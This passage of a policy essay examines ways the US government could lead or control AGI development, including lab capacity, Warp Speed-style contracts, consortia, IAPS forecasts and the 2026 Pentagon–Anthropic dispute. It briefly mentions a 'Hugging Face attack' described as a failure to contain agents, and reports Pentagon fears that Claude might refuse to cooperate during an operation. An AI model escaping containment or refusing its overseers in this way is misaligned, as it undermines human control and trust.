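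One can also ask what El Capitan could train. It has about 44,000 AMD processors, each with a peak speed of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format suited to AI. At 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

44,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

By Berg and Ho's figures, this is about 15 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so the laboratories have some useful capacity. But it is less than a six-hundredth of the compute that Berg and Ho thought a national project could put into a training run by the end of 2027, and the weapons scientists would be without their machine for more than three months.

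In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice might need 200 megawatts with cooling, which would narrow the gap with xAI's Colossus 2 but still be about a fifth of its capacity.

Peak speed also doesn't guarantee that a machine can finish a long training run. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood draws on experience in both government supercomputing and the AI industry to argue that government machines are far behind commercial ones in resilience, the ability to keep a huge job going when parts fail. He would love to see a top-ten machine at a government laboratory train a model with a trillion weights to completion, instead of running only the few steps needed for a paper. He wrote in 2024 and gives no failure rates, so this is an informed opinion,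 and a full-length trial could settle the question.

Good comparisons of pay are scarce. The main civil-service scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and Lockwood thinks competitive offers to AI experts would have to exceed the president's $400,000 salary. A contractor-operated laboratory can pay more than the civil-service limit, but it can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Lockwood also doubts that money would be enough, because slow decisions and poor management of weak performers put ambitious people off.

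### A cluster on a military base

In its January 2025 *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that works on technology and national security, called instead for a "world-class AGI cluster on a regional military installation" to serve Washington. The president's AI czar would oversee the project and a general officer would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

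SCSP's reasons are that the government would have ready access to AGI applications built for national purposes, and that quick permits and military engineers would speed up construction. The cluster would be one of several parallel "moonshot" programmes, because SCSP thinks that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the country has the resources to try different approaches at once. A White House steering committee would start the programmes within six months, modelled on the 1940 committee that drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb.

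The case for speed is plausible but incomplete. A base has land and guards, but a large cluster also needs a power supply that the Army may not have, and building on federal land does not by itself exempt a project from environmental review. The memo gives no size or budget for the cluster. It also doesn't settle who would train the models, and lists the division of roles between government and companies as an open question. Its chosen precedent, Warp Speed, suggests that companies would train them, since a general ran the logistics but drug firms developed the vaccines. Under that arrangement, the government could lead the project and own the machines while companies owned most of the know-how.

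In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and the Oak Ridge reservation, for private developers to build AI data centres on. This could bring much larger machines close to the laboratories, but a company that owns the building and the chips would be the government's tenant and would control its own training runs unless the lease or another contract provided otherwise.

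### Publicly owned AI and its critic

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that the government own and run much more. It divides the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. The government would build public data centres, train models on them and employ its own AI experts. Private AI would continue alongside, under rules like those for public utilities, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

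They find existing federal programmes too dependent on industry. One example is FASST, an Energy Department plan that predates Genesis and had a requested budget of $455 million. They expected it to rely partly on private infrastructure. By that standard, Genesis would also be too dependent, since it uses donated computing and model access.

They argue that if the government depends on a few companies, a supplier can raise prices, demand concessions or withhold a service because its owner disagrees with a policy. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. They also argue that if a dangerous superintelligence appears, public employees in a closed, classified facility should be the first to deal with it, because those employees answer to the public and have no product to release. They add that the government has decades of experience guarding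 nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

Lockwood replies that the laboratories the project would build on are already partnerships. UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge, companies such as IBM and HPE build the computers, and much of the software used to train AI is open source, so anyone, including the government, can help develop it. He argues that the state has advanced science for decades without owning every layer of the technology. He also calls it "not tractable, full stop" for the state to compete head-to-head with the largest AI companies.

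Lockwood is right that a national laboratory would still depend on contractors, but he doesn't separate dependence on an operator from dependence on a model supplier, and the difference matters to an AGI project. If the government falls out with UT-Battelle, it can replace the operator and keep the site, the machines and most of the staff, whereas if it falls out with the supplier of a model, it may lose the model. Sitaraman and Pascal worry about the second kind of dependence, and Lockwood's examples from supercomputing don't resolve that concern. He asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a critical product over a policy difference. The Pentagon's experience in 2026 is not quite an example of that, but OpenAI's contracts did rule out certain military uses, and replacing Anthropic's models in classified work took preparation.

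Neither side has much evidence on security. Lockwood claims that frontier companies guard their facilities at least as well as the government guards classified data centres, but offers no more data than his opponents do. He fairly points out that the government's record with nuclear weapons comes from a field where private firms may not compete. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened his portrayal of the industry as careful, though it was a failure to contain agents, and nobody has tried to contain equally capable agents in a government laboratory.

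His objection about money and continuity has held up better. He notes that when Congress fails to pass a budget, a data centre full of expensive chips may sit idle. His employer, a contractor, kept paying him through one such lapse. An operator might cover salaries for a few weeks, but it could hardly cover the cost of a frontier training run.

### What the laboratories could take on now

The laboratories could host a finished model almost immediately. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. Running a model for a limited number of cleared users takes far fewer chips than training it, and the laboratories already have the network, guards and vetting. The same arrangement would work for classified uses. For a government-led project, though, the contract would have to give the government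 a copy it could deploy on its own terms.

National laboratories are also well suited to testing models, especially where the dangerous knowledge is itself secret. A company can't check whether its model reveals secret nuclear weapons information if its staff aren't allowed to know that information. Government nuclear specialists began testing Anthropic's models for this risk in 2024. Verifying treaties takes similar skills, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes basing that work at a laboratory such as Sandia.

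The national laboratories could not carry out a frontier training run on their present machines, and Genesis's budget would not buy the machines they would need. They also have too few people who know how to do it. Even with generous funding, more chips would take years to arrive. Until then, a laboratory that received the weights of an AGI could keep them safe and study them, but it could run only a small number of copies, far fewer than a large company could use for research.

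## Contracts with one company or a consortium of companies

AI companies already have the chips and researchers that the national laboratories lack, so a government that wants AGI could pay one or more companies to build it. Supporters of this approach often cite Operation Warp Speed, which worked very well for Covid-19 vaccines. But its contracts left companies in charge of things that a government leading an AGI project would need to control itself.

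### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses of vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The programme's leaders included Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, and General Gustave Perna. The Pentagon signed the production contracts, and Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories.

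The programme backed six vaccines, two using each of three technologies. Pfizer's and Moderna's used messenger RNA, a method new to vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, after trials found each about 95% effective. Supply took longer, with companies having released 63.7 million doses by the end of January and 226 million by late March.

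Operation Warp Speed cost roughly $18 billion, according to D'Souza and Snyder's *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counts at least $20 billion in commitments by mid-March 2021, including some made after the new administration had dropped the programme's name. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 140,000 American lives within six months and brought nearly $2 trillion in economic benefits. *Lives Saved from Vaccination* (2021), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, suggests that no government programme may ever have had a better ratio of benefits to costs.

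The joint command ended at the start of 2022, when the health department took sole charge. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that the department had not dealt with the loss of defence officials with specialised skills. An AGI project could easily outlast the emergency that started it, so it would need its own permanent staff.

### Why it funded several companies at once

D'Souza and Snyder use a simplified example to show the value of funding companies in parallel. Take the four vaccines that seemed likeliest to succeed, each with a 29% chance. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work is

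1 − (1 − 0.29)⁴ ≈ 75%.

But three of the four relied on the same technique, an inactivated virus, and a flaw in it could have made all three fail. Allowing for this cuts the estimate to 63%. Replacing one of the three with a messenger RNA vaccine, which had only a 22% chance of success, raises it to 66%. That increase is worth a lot when success is worth trillions of dollars. Funding the vaccines one after another might have been cheaper, but could have taken years longer.

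This argument applies only partly to AGI. Frontier companies train broadly similar models, so a weakness in their shared approach could hold all of them back, and a government that wanted real variety would also have to pay for less promising methods. Each additional contractor also gives thieves another target. If, for illustration, each of four companies had a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The government needed only one vaccine company to succeed, but with AGI it may also need every company to keep its weights secure.

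### What the vaccine companies agreed to

Pfizer accepted the least government involvement. It developed its vaccine without Warp Speed money and in July 2020 agreed to sell 100 million doses at $19.50 each. The government owed nothing until the regulator had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses.

Moderna needed cash sooner. The health department awarded it $430 million in April for trials and other development work, and in August the Pentagon ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with options on 400 million more at $16.50. Moderna received payments as it reached agreed milestones, before its vaccine was authorised. It also qualified for a bonus of $3 a dose because authorisation came before 31 January 2021. The other four companies had milestone payments too.

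The early money bought information as well as speed. According to GAO, all the companies except Pfizer agreed to have officials in their factories, where they could see production problems as they arose. (GAO says that these five companies all received some development funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists Novavax, one of the five, as selling doses only.)

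The companies kept their inventions. The government generally obtained rights to technical data from production, such as batch records, but not to the vaccine formulas or the know-how for making them. Five of the six contracts, again excluding Pfizer's, required a company that chose to stop making its vaccine or went bankrupt to license the technology so that another manufacturer could supply the government. This clause did not cover quality problems, price rises or a wish for more supply. Defence officials acknowledged that a new manufacturer would need the right expertise and facilities, and that the transfer might take more time and money than it was worth.

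The government owned the doses it bought, and the public got them free. The closest AI equivalent of a dose is an answer from a model that a company runs on its own servers. A government that bought AGI this way could get as many answers as it liked without holding the model's weights, so the arrangement would fail the acquisition half of the IAPS test. A contract like Pfizer's would also fail the other half, because Pfizer decided for itself whether to develop a vaccine.

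### Where the comparison fails

Regulatory approval gave the vaccine contracts a clear trigger for payment. Companies ran trials with thousands of volunteers, and an independent regulator judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks. No regulator has a comparable test for AGI. The AIR-10 test might be used instead, but it does not measure whether a system is safe. Moderna's bonus for early authorisation was fairly harmless because the regulator still had to approve the vaccine. The same bonus in an AGI contract would pay a company to hurry, with only the customer to check its work.

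Theft would also matter far more with AGI than with a vaccine. If a foreign government had stolen Moderna's formula and managed to produce the vaccine, the main result would have been more vaccinated people. Someone who stole an AGI's weights could remove any safeguards its developer had trained into it and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research.

Government money would influence AI companies less than it influenced vaccine makers in 2020. Operation Warp Speed's $18 billion is less than 2% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies now spend on AI infrastructure, and AI companies don't need a government order to know that customers exist. Warp Speed also drew on decades of messenger RNA research and experience with an earlier SARS epidemic, so its task was mostly to finish, test and manufacture something that scientists already roughly knew how to make. One of the main disagreements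 among AI researchers is whether AGI is at that stage.

D'Souza and Snyder think the model fits best when a problem is large and urgent and its solution would benefit many people who don't pay for it. A race to AGI might well meet these conditions. But they warn that Warp Speed spent its budget with fewer of the usual checks against waste and fraud. That risk was tolerable in a programme that bought vaccines, but it would be more serious in an AGI project, where officials subject to fewer checks would be acquiring a system that could make them very powerful.

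### Levers over a defence contractor

The US government has more ways to control a weapons maker than it had to control the vaccine companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that the government usually owns no shares in companies such as Lockheed Martin, yet controls them far more than it does most businesses.

Much of the government's control over a contractor comes from being its main buyer. A company that makes fighter jets cannot easily find another customer if the Pentagon is unhappy. But frontier AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world, so the Pentagon's business is not essential to them. The government could make itself the only buyer by banning other sales, but it would then have to replace all the lost revenue.

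Security clearances let the government decide who may work on a project. Export rules called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations limit the technology and information a contractor may share with foreign nationals. Both would be effective controls on an AI company, but they might be too restrictive. One IAPS participant worried that military or intelligence control could shut out the company's foreign researchers.

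The Defense Contract Management Agency places government employees inside contractors' plants to check production, quality and compliance. Inspectors at an AI company could similarly monitor training logs, security measures and safety test results. They would need technical expertise, however, and the government would have to compete with the companies to hire people who have it.

A federal committee reviews foreign investments and can block a purchase or limit a foreign owner's votes and access to information. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put its own orders first. Informal links may matter just as much if AI develops too quickly for written rules. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials based inside the company.

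Companies can also influence the government. Defence contractors lobby, hire former officials and spread their factories across politically important districts. Bostrom expects AI companies to try similar tactics but thinks they may be more exposed to a government takeover, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

### The clauses an AGI contract would need

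None of these levers determines who controls a particular model, so the contract would have to specify that. The vaccine agreements and the two parts of the IAPS test suggest what the contract should cover.

The contract would have to name the officials who can start, pause or end a training run, and define a run broadly enough that the company could not continue the same work as "fine-tuning" or internal research. Under the vaccine contracts, the government could order Moderna to stop work for up to 30 days, but the stated penalty for continuing was that Moderna could not claim an adjustment to its payment. An AI company with rich investors might accept that penalty. The government would therefore need another way to enforce its orders, such as requiring the run to take place in a data centre where its own staff can cut the power.

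The company would have to deliver the weights and the software needed to run them, not just batch records, and the government would need the right to modify and copy them. Delivery at several points during training would be safer than a single delivery at the end, when the company would have the most reason to delay. IAPS allows the company to keep a copy, which would make the contract cheaper but require guarding the weights in two places.

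**Deploying and selling.** The vaccine makers remained free to sell to other countries. An AGI contractor would want to sell its model too, while the government might want to delay a release or exclude some customers. The company might also ask for limits on government use like those in OpenAI's defence contracts, which would prevent the government from deploying its copy as it saw fit. The company's internal use of the model should have a separate rule, because a contractor that never sold the model but used it to build the next one could gain more than it would from any customer.

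**Liability.** A US emergency law shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits over Covid-19 vaccines. The government also has long-standing powers to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, including nuclear work. An AI accident could easily cost more than the company is worth, so a contractor would probably demand similar protection. But complete protection would give it less reason to be careful. The government could reasonably pay for harm caused by its own decisions, such as deploying the model against the company's advice, while the company remains liable if it hides test results or ignores security rules.

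**Breach.** The usual remedy in the vaccine contracts was to end the agreement and, in most cases, pay for the work done so far. This would be almost useless against an AI company that broke its contract halfway through a training run, because the company would still have a partly trained model and no government supervision. The government would need the right to take over the run, with the latest weights, the code and help from the engineers, as well as somewhere to finish it. The engineers' help would matter because, as the vaccine officials found, a right to someone else's technology is of little use without people who know how to use it.

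The more of these clauses the government obtains, the more the company gives up and the more it is likely to charge. A contractor that accepted all of them would still belong to its shareholders, but it would be running its most important project for the government.

### One contractor or a consortium

With a single contractor, the government has one set of managers to deal with, one main copy of the weights to protect and one company to inspect. It also becomes dependent on that company. If the relationship breaks down, the other developers may be too far behind to take over.

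In a consortium, the companies would pool their researchers and chips in one project. Warp Speed kept its six vaccines as separate projects, so it was not a consortium in this sense. An AGI programme that copied it would consist of parallel contracts, and IAPS would presumably count the winner as a single contractor.

Participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave reasons to expect either a consortium or a contract with one company. Four thought Washington would not want to "pick a winner" and would rather draw on expertise from across the industry. One pointed to OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, in which the company has said it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. However, two thought rivalry would make it hard for companies to work together, and two doubted that the administration of the time would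 want to organise such a large collaboration. A consortium might also take too long to set up if AGI were close.

Two participants thought that a company might welcome a contract. It would get money for something it already wanted to do, and perhaps some legal protection. A company that cared about safety would gain a say over the pace of development and the precautions. Some companies might sign because they feared that the government would otherwise force them. If the government chose only one company, that company could hire talented people from the others, so it might end up with many of the researchers a consortium would have had.

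Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed the SEMATECH consortium in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were taking over the chip market. According to the Hamiltonian Journal, the members paid half of its $200 million annual budget and the Pentagon paid the rest. The members set the research agenda, but SEMATECH could not sell chips, which kept it from competing with them. Its board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money after the 1996 fiscal year. The Hamiltonian Journal directly credits SEMATECH with the recovery of the US chip industry, but does not separate the consortium's effect from other changes in the market.

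SEMATECH is weaker evidence for an AGI consortium than it seems. Its members shared manufacturing research, used it to improve their own factories, and kept competing with each other. Members of an AGI consortium would have to share the product itself and the profits they now compete for.

### Proposals for an American programme

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed that the government define AIR-10 and set tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate computing power and infrastructure. The government would also protect companies from foreign spies, arrange partnerships with allies and manage public announcements. Laye was "certain" that the plan would produce AIR-10 within a year.

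Setting official tests is a good idea because it would give AI part of what it lacks compared with vaccines. The one-year promise is much less well supported. Laye doesn't estimate the compute or research required, and Warp Speed's one year followed decades of work on messenger RNA. He also claims that the IAPS workshop confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but the workshop estimated how likely various projects were, not whether they were feasible, and it gave a government-led project about a one-in-three chance.

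Benson Pham's essay in the Hamiltonian Journal gives a fuller plan for the consortium that he wants to add to the Genesis Mission. He argues that even rich companies cannot solve problems such as waits of up to seven years for a connection to the electricity grid. His National AGI Consortium would have three jobs:

- speed up power supplies and permits, and arrange shared access to computing through the national laboratories;
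- pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as evaluation standards and ways to understand the inner workings of models;
- keep federal contracts competitive, so that no company monopolises the resources they pay for.

Private companies would hold a majority on the consortium's board and match the federal money, which the government would release as the consortium reached milestones. Independent auditors and the Defense Department would oversee the consortium, which would close unless Congress renewed it every five years.

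Pham takes seriously the risk of capture, in which companies bend the programme to their own benefit. He relies on audits, competition and the expiry date to prevent it. But a board with a private majority makes capture harder to prevent, because the companies receiving much of the help would also outvote the officials. He hopes to build lasting political support by spreading the work among power-producing states, defence districts and research universities. This might sustain the programme, but it would also make Congress less willing to let it expire.

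Neither proposal would create a government-led AGI project. Laye would leave the companies in charge of their own training runs, and Pham would forbid his consortium to develop its own AGI products.

### The IAPS forecasts

The IAPS workshop produced the best available estimate of how likely Washington is to go further than this. Its organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were specialists in US AI policy, whose backgrounds included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

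The three-hour online session used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method for combining expert opinions, but it doesn't push the group towards consensus. After some training in forecasting, the participants made their estimates alone. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, studied historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged.

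The main question assumed that AIR-10 would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035, and asked how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The average answer was 34%. The policy specialists were more inclined to expect a government project (40%) than the forecasters were (28%). The participants also divided their estimates among the five forms:

| Form of project | Probability | Share of the 34% |
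|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | 41% |
| Voluntary contractor | 9% | 26% |
| Government laboratory | 4% | 12% |
| Nationalization midway | 4% | 12% |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | 9% |

Voluntary contracts and consortia together make up about two-thirds of the total. Consortia may lead partly because they were defined broadly, as two participants noted.

Four participants thought government laboratories were too far behind in compute and especially in talent. The government could conceivably ban AGI research at private companies and then hire their staff. A sudden disaster might lead to nationalization, but three participants thought the political climate was unfavorable, and one thought employees might resign in protest. Five thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Two others saw no need to compel companies to build something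 they were already trying to build.

Four participants doubted there would be time for any of this, because AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a project under way. Faster research is also less dramatic than a new weapon, so officials might not notice it.

The participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there was one. Four argued that national security would be the main reason for having the project, and three mentioned the Defense Department's large budget. Individual participants cited the Energy Department's supercomputers and the bad impression that a military project might make as reasons for civilian control. Multiplying the 46% by the 34% chance that the first AIR-10 would come from a government project gives an overall chance of about 16% that it would come from one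 under military or intelligence control.

### Thirty-five earlier technologies

The historical data covered 35 American technologies in five groups, known as reference classes. IAPS calculated how often a government-led project had developed the technologies in each class.

| Reference class | What it includes | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions with many uses across the economy | 40% |
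| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult but feasible goals that a serious field was trying to reach | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI developments | Widely cited and historically significant US models | 23% |

AGI could belong to all five classes, and who would be expected to lead the project depends heavily on which class matters most. Past projects suggest the government would lead if AGI is above all a very expensive project, and a company would if it is simply the next AI model. IAPS built a statistical tool that let participants choose how to weight each class. With equal weights, the tool estimated a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

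Eight of the eleven participants raised their main forecast slightly because of these data. Their first estimates still closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They may have been right to change their forecasts so little. One participant observed that the government had led fewer such projects since the Cold War, and past AI developments, the class closest to AGI, had the lowest figure. The classes are also small, so reclassifying a single invention could noticeably change the result.

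### How far to trust the forecasts

Each participant gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. For the main forecast, this range ran from 11% to 61% on average, so a government project could be quite unlikely or more likely than not. Discussion did not narrow the ranges, which were slightly wider at the end of the workshop than at the beginning.

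With only eleven participants, a different group might have given a noticeably different average. IAPS tried other statistical methods and got broadly similar results, but these methods cannot correct for the choice of participants. There is also little evidence on how accurate such workshops' forecasts are over a decade. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a much lower figure, 13%, on the somewhat different question of whether a government project would develop "transformative AI".

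The forecasts date from May 2025 at the latest, and events since then point in both directions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed it was willing to interrupt the release of a company's models. A month later, the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to the shock that one participant thought might lead to nationalization. President Trump has since created an AI task force and added AI to his intelligence director's duties. These events suggest the government is less committed to a supporting role than four of the participants expected.

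No AGI contract or consortium of the kind forecast has become public. Congress has resisted even the modest Genesis budget, while private spending has grown enormously. If the first AIR-10 system is now close, the forecasts for consortia and laboratories should probably be lowered the most, because these take longest to set up. A contract with one leading company would be quicker to arrange, and waiting for a company to finish the system and then demanding a copy would be quicker still.

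## Government control of existing companies by compulsion, shareholding or nationalization

A government that can't get the contract it wants may try to control AI companies without their consent. People often call this nationalization, but the word can be unclear, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* It can mean anything from close supervision to outright seizure. In 2026 the US government used some of the milder measures and threatened one company with a harsher one.

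### From promises to ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expect the US government to gain control of the frontier companies gradually, while shareholders still own them. They list thirteen sets of tools covering management, limits on operations, security and finance. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to near-direct control. The personnel tools, for instance, range from limits on sharing sensitive information to requiring researchers to work for the government.

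The article presents a full takeover as a last resort. American policymakers mostly believe in markets, and the laboratories inside companies such as Google and Meta are so entangled with the rest of the business that seizing them would send share prices down sharply and start a huge legal fight. A reader objected in the comments that these obstacles would hardly matter if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence. The reply, now more than two years old, was that officials might well take three to five years to become that alarmed, and would try some of the milder tools in the meantime.

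| Tool | Power over training | Access to the model | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | None that a court would enforce | Whatever the company offers | White House accord, 2026 |
| Mandatory oversight | Can include a power to halt | Inspection and testing | No broad federal law yet |
| Compulsory order | Can put government orders first | Disputed | Threat to Anthropic, 2026 |
| Equity stake | Depends on the votes and vetoes attached | None by itself | Intel, 2025 |
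| Full takeover | Complete | Complete | Steel mills, 1952, until the Supreme Court ruled against it |

Only a full takeover would meet both halves of the IAPS test by itself, and only if it happened before training ended. The table's order is approximate, since a small non-voting stake gives a government less control than a strict inspection law.

### The White House accord and Clayton's task force

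At the White House on 29 September 2026, leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). President Trump called this commitment to self-policing "morally binding" (The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026)). A company that broke it might face embarrassment and the president's anger, but the accord itself carries no legal penalty.

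Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has not been presented as a conventional regulator (Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*). Its one fixed task is to report within 120 days, by early February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Its announced remit does not let it halt a training run or demand a copy of a model.

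Members of the Super Intelligence Force have powers in their other jobs. KUNR lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and can investigate companies, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group could therefore become influential without any new law. But Clayton has rejected calls for a pause and thinks not being first is the greater risk, so he seems unlikely to press for power to stop development.

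Mandatory oversight would need Congress, which has passed no law broadly regulating AI development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies. Subpoenas would give legislators information about training runs but no say over them. A president can sometimes achieve more by lobbying a company directly. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it.

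### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude for its internal AI portal. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control.

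On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. As the court later observed, these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

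Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Negotiations continued, and Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here."

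Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. The California court granted it a preliminary order in March, and the D.C. court refused one in April (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no reasonable basis for treating Anthropic as one.

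On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority required no hostile intent because the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person". The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

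Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the California injunction blocks the wider measures.

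By blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon lost a supplier and gained no control over any model. It had valued Claude enough to keep using it in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A blacklist is a weak threat to a company with many other customers and investors. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

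The court record also shows that a copy of a model is worth little without its developer. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or read what officials typed, so only the contract prevented the two forbidden uses. But the installed model could not improve, and a better version had to come from a new training run at Anthropic.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

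Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Title I mainly allows the president to require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act covers much more than weapons, and CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* argues that it could be useful for AI.

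Using the first power to get chips and generators sooner is fairly simple, but using it to make a company supply a model against its will is less so. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether the government can do this depends on exactly what it demands, and that the ambiguities in the law could favor either side.

If the Pentagon had ordered the existing Claude without the two restrictions, either side might have won a dispute over whether Anthropic could refuse. The Commerce Department's rules under Title I let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of these terms. The government could have replied that the terms weren't regularly established, because Anthropic already gave the Pentagon looser terms than its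 commercial customers and had offered to loosen them further.

An order to retrain Claude, or to train an AGI, would be harder to defend, because the same rules let a supplier refuse to provide something it doesn't supply. The statute is broader and refers to anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made before, but the company was already preparing to make them and didn't fight the order in court. The rules also protect some items that a company makes only for its own use. A developer that kept its best model in-house to speed up research might rely on that exception.

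The allocation power might reach further, perhaps to data centres. It is also the power courts know least about, because it has barely been tested since the Korean War, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. A president who used it to take over a company's computing capacity would risk a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome.

Title I of the Defense Production Act doesn't give the government ownership of a company or its model weights. Title II of the original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The priority power in Title I expressly excludes contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to make anyone work on a project. The criminal penalty for wilful disobedience is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier company, but the risk of prison might deter its managers, and the government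 could also ask a court for an injunction.

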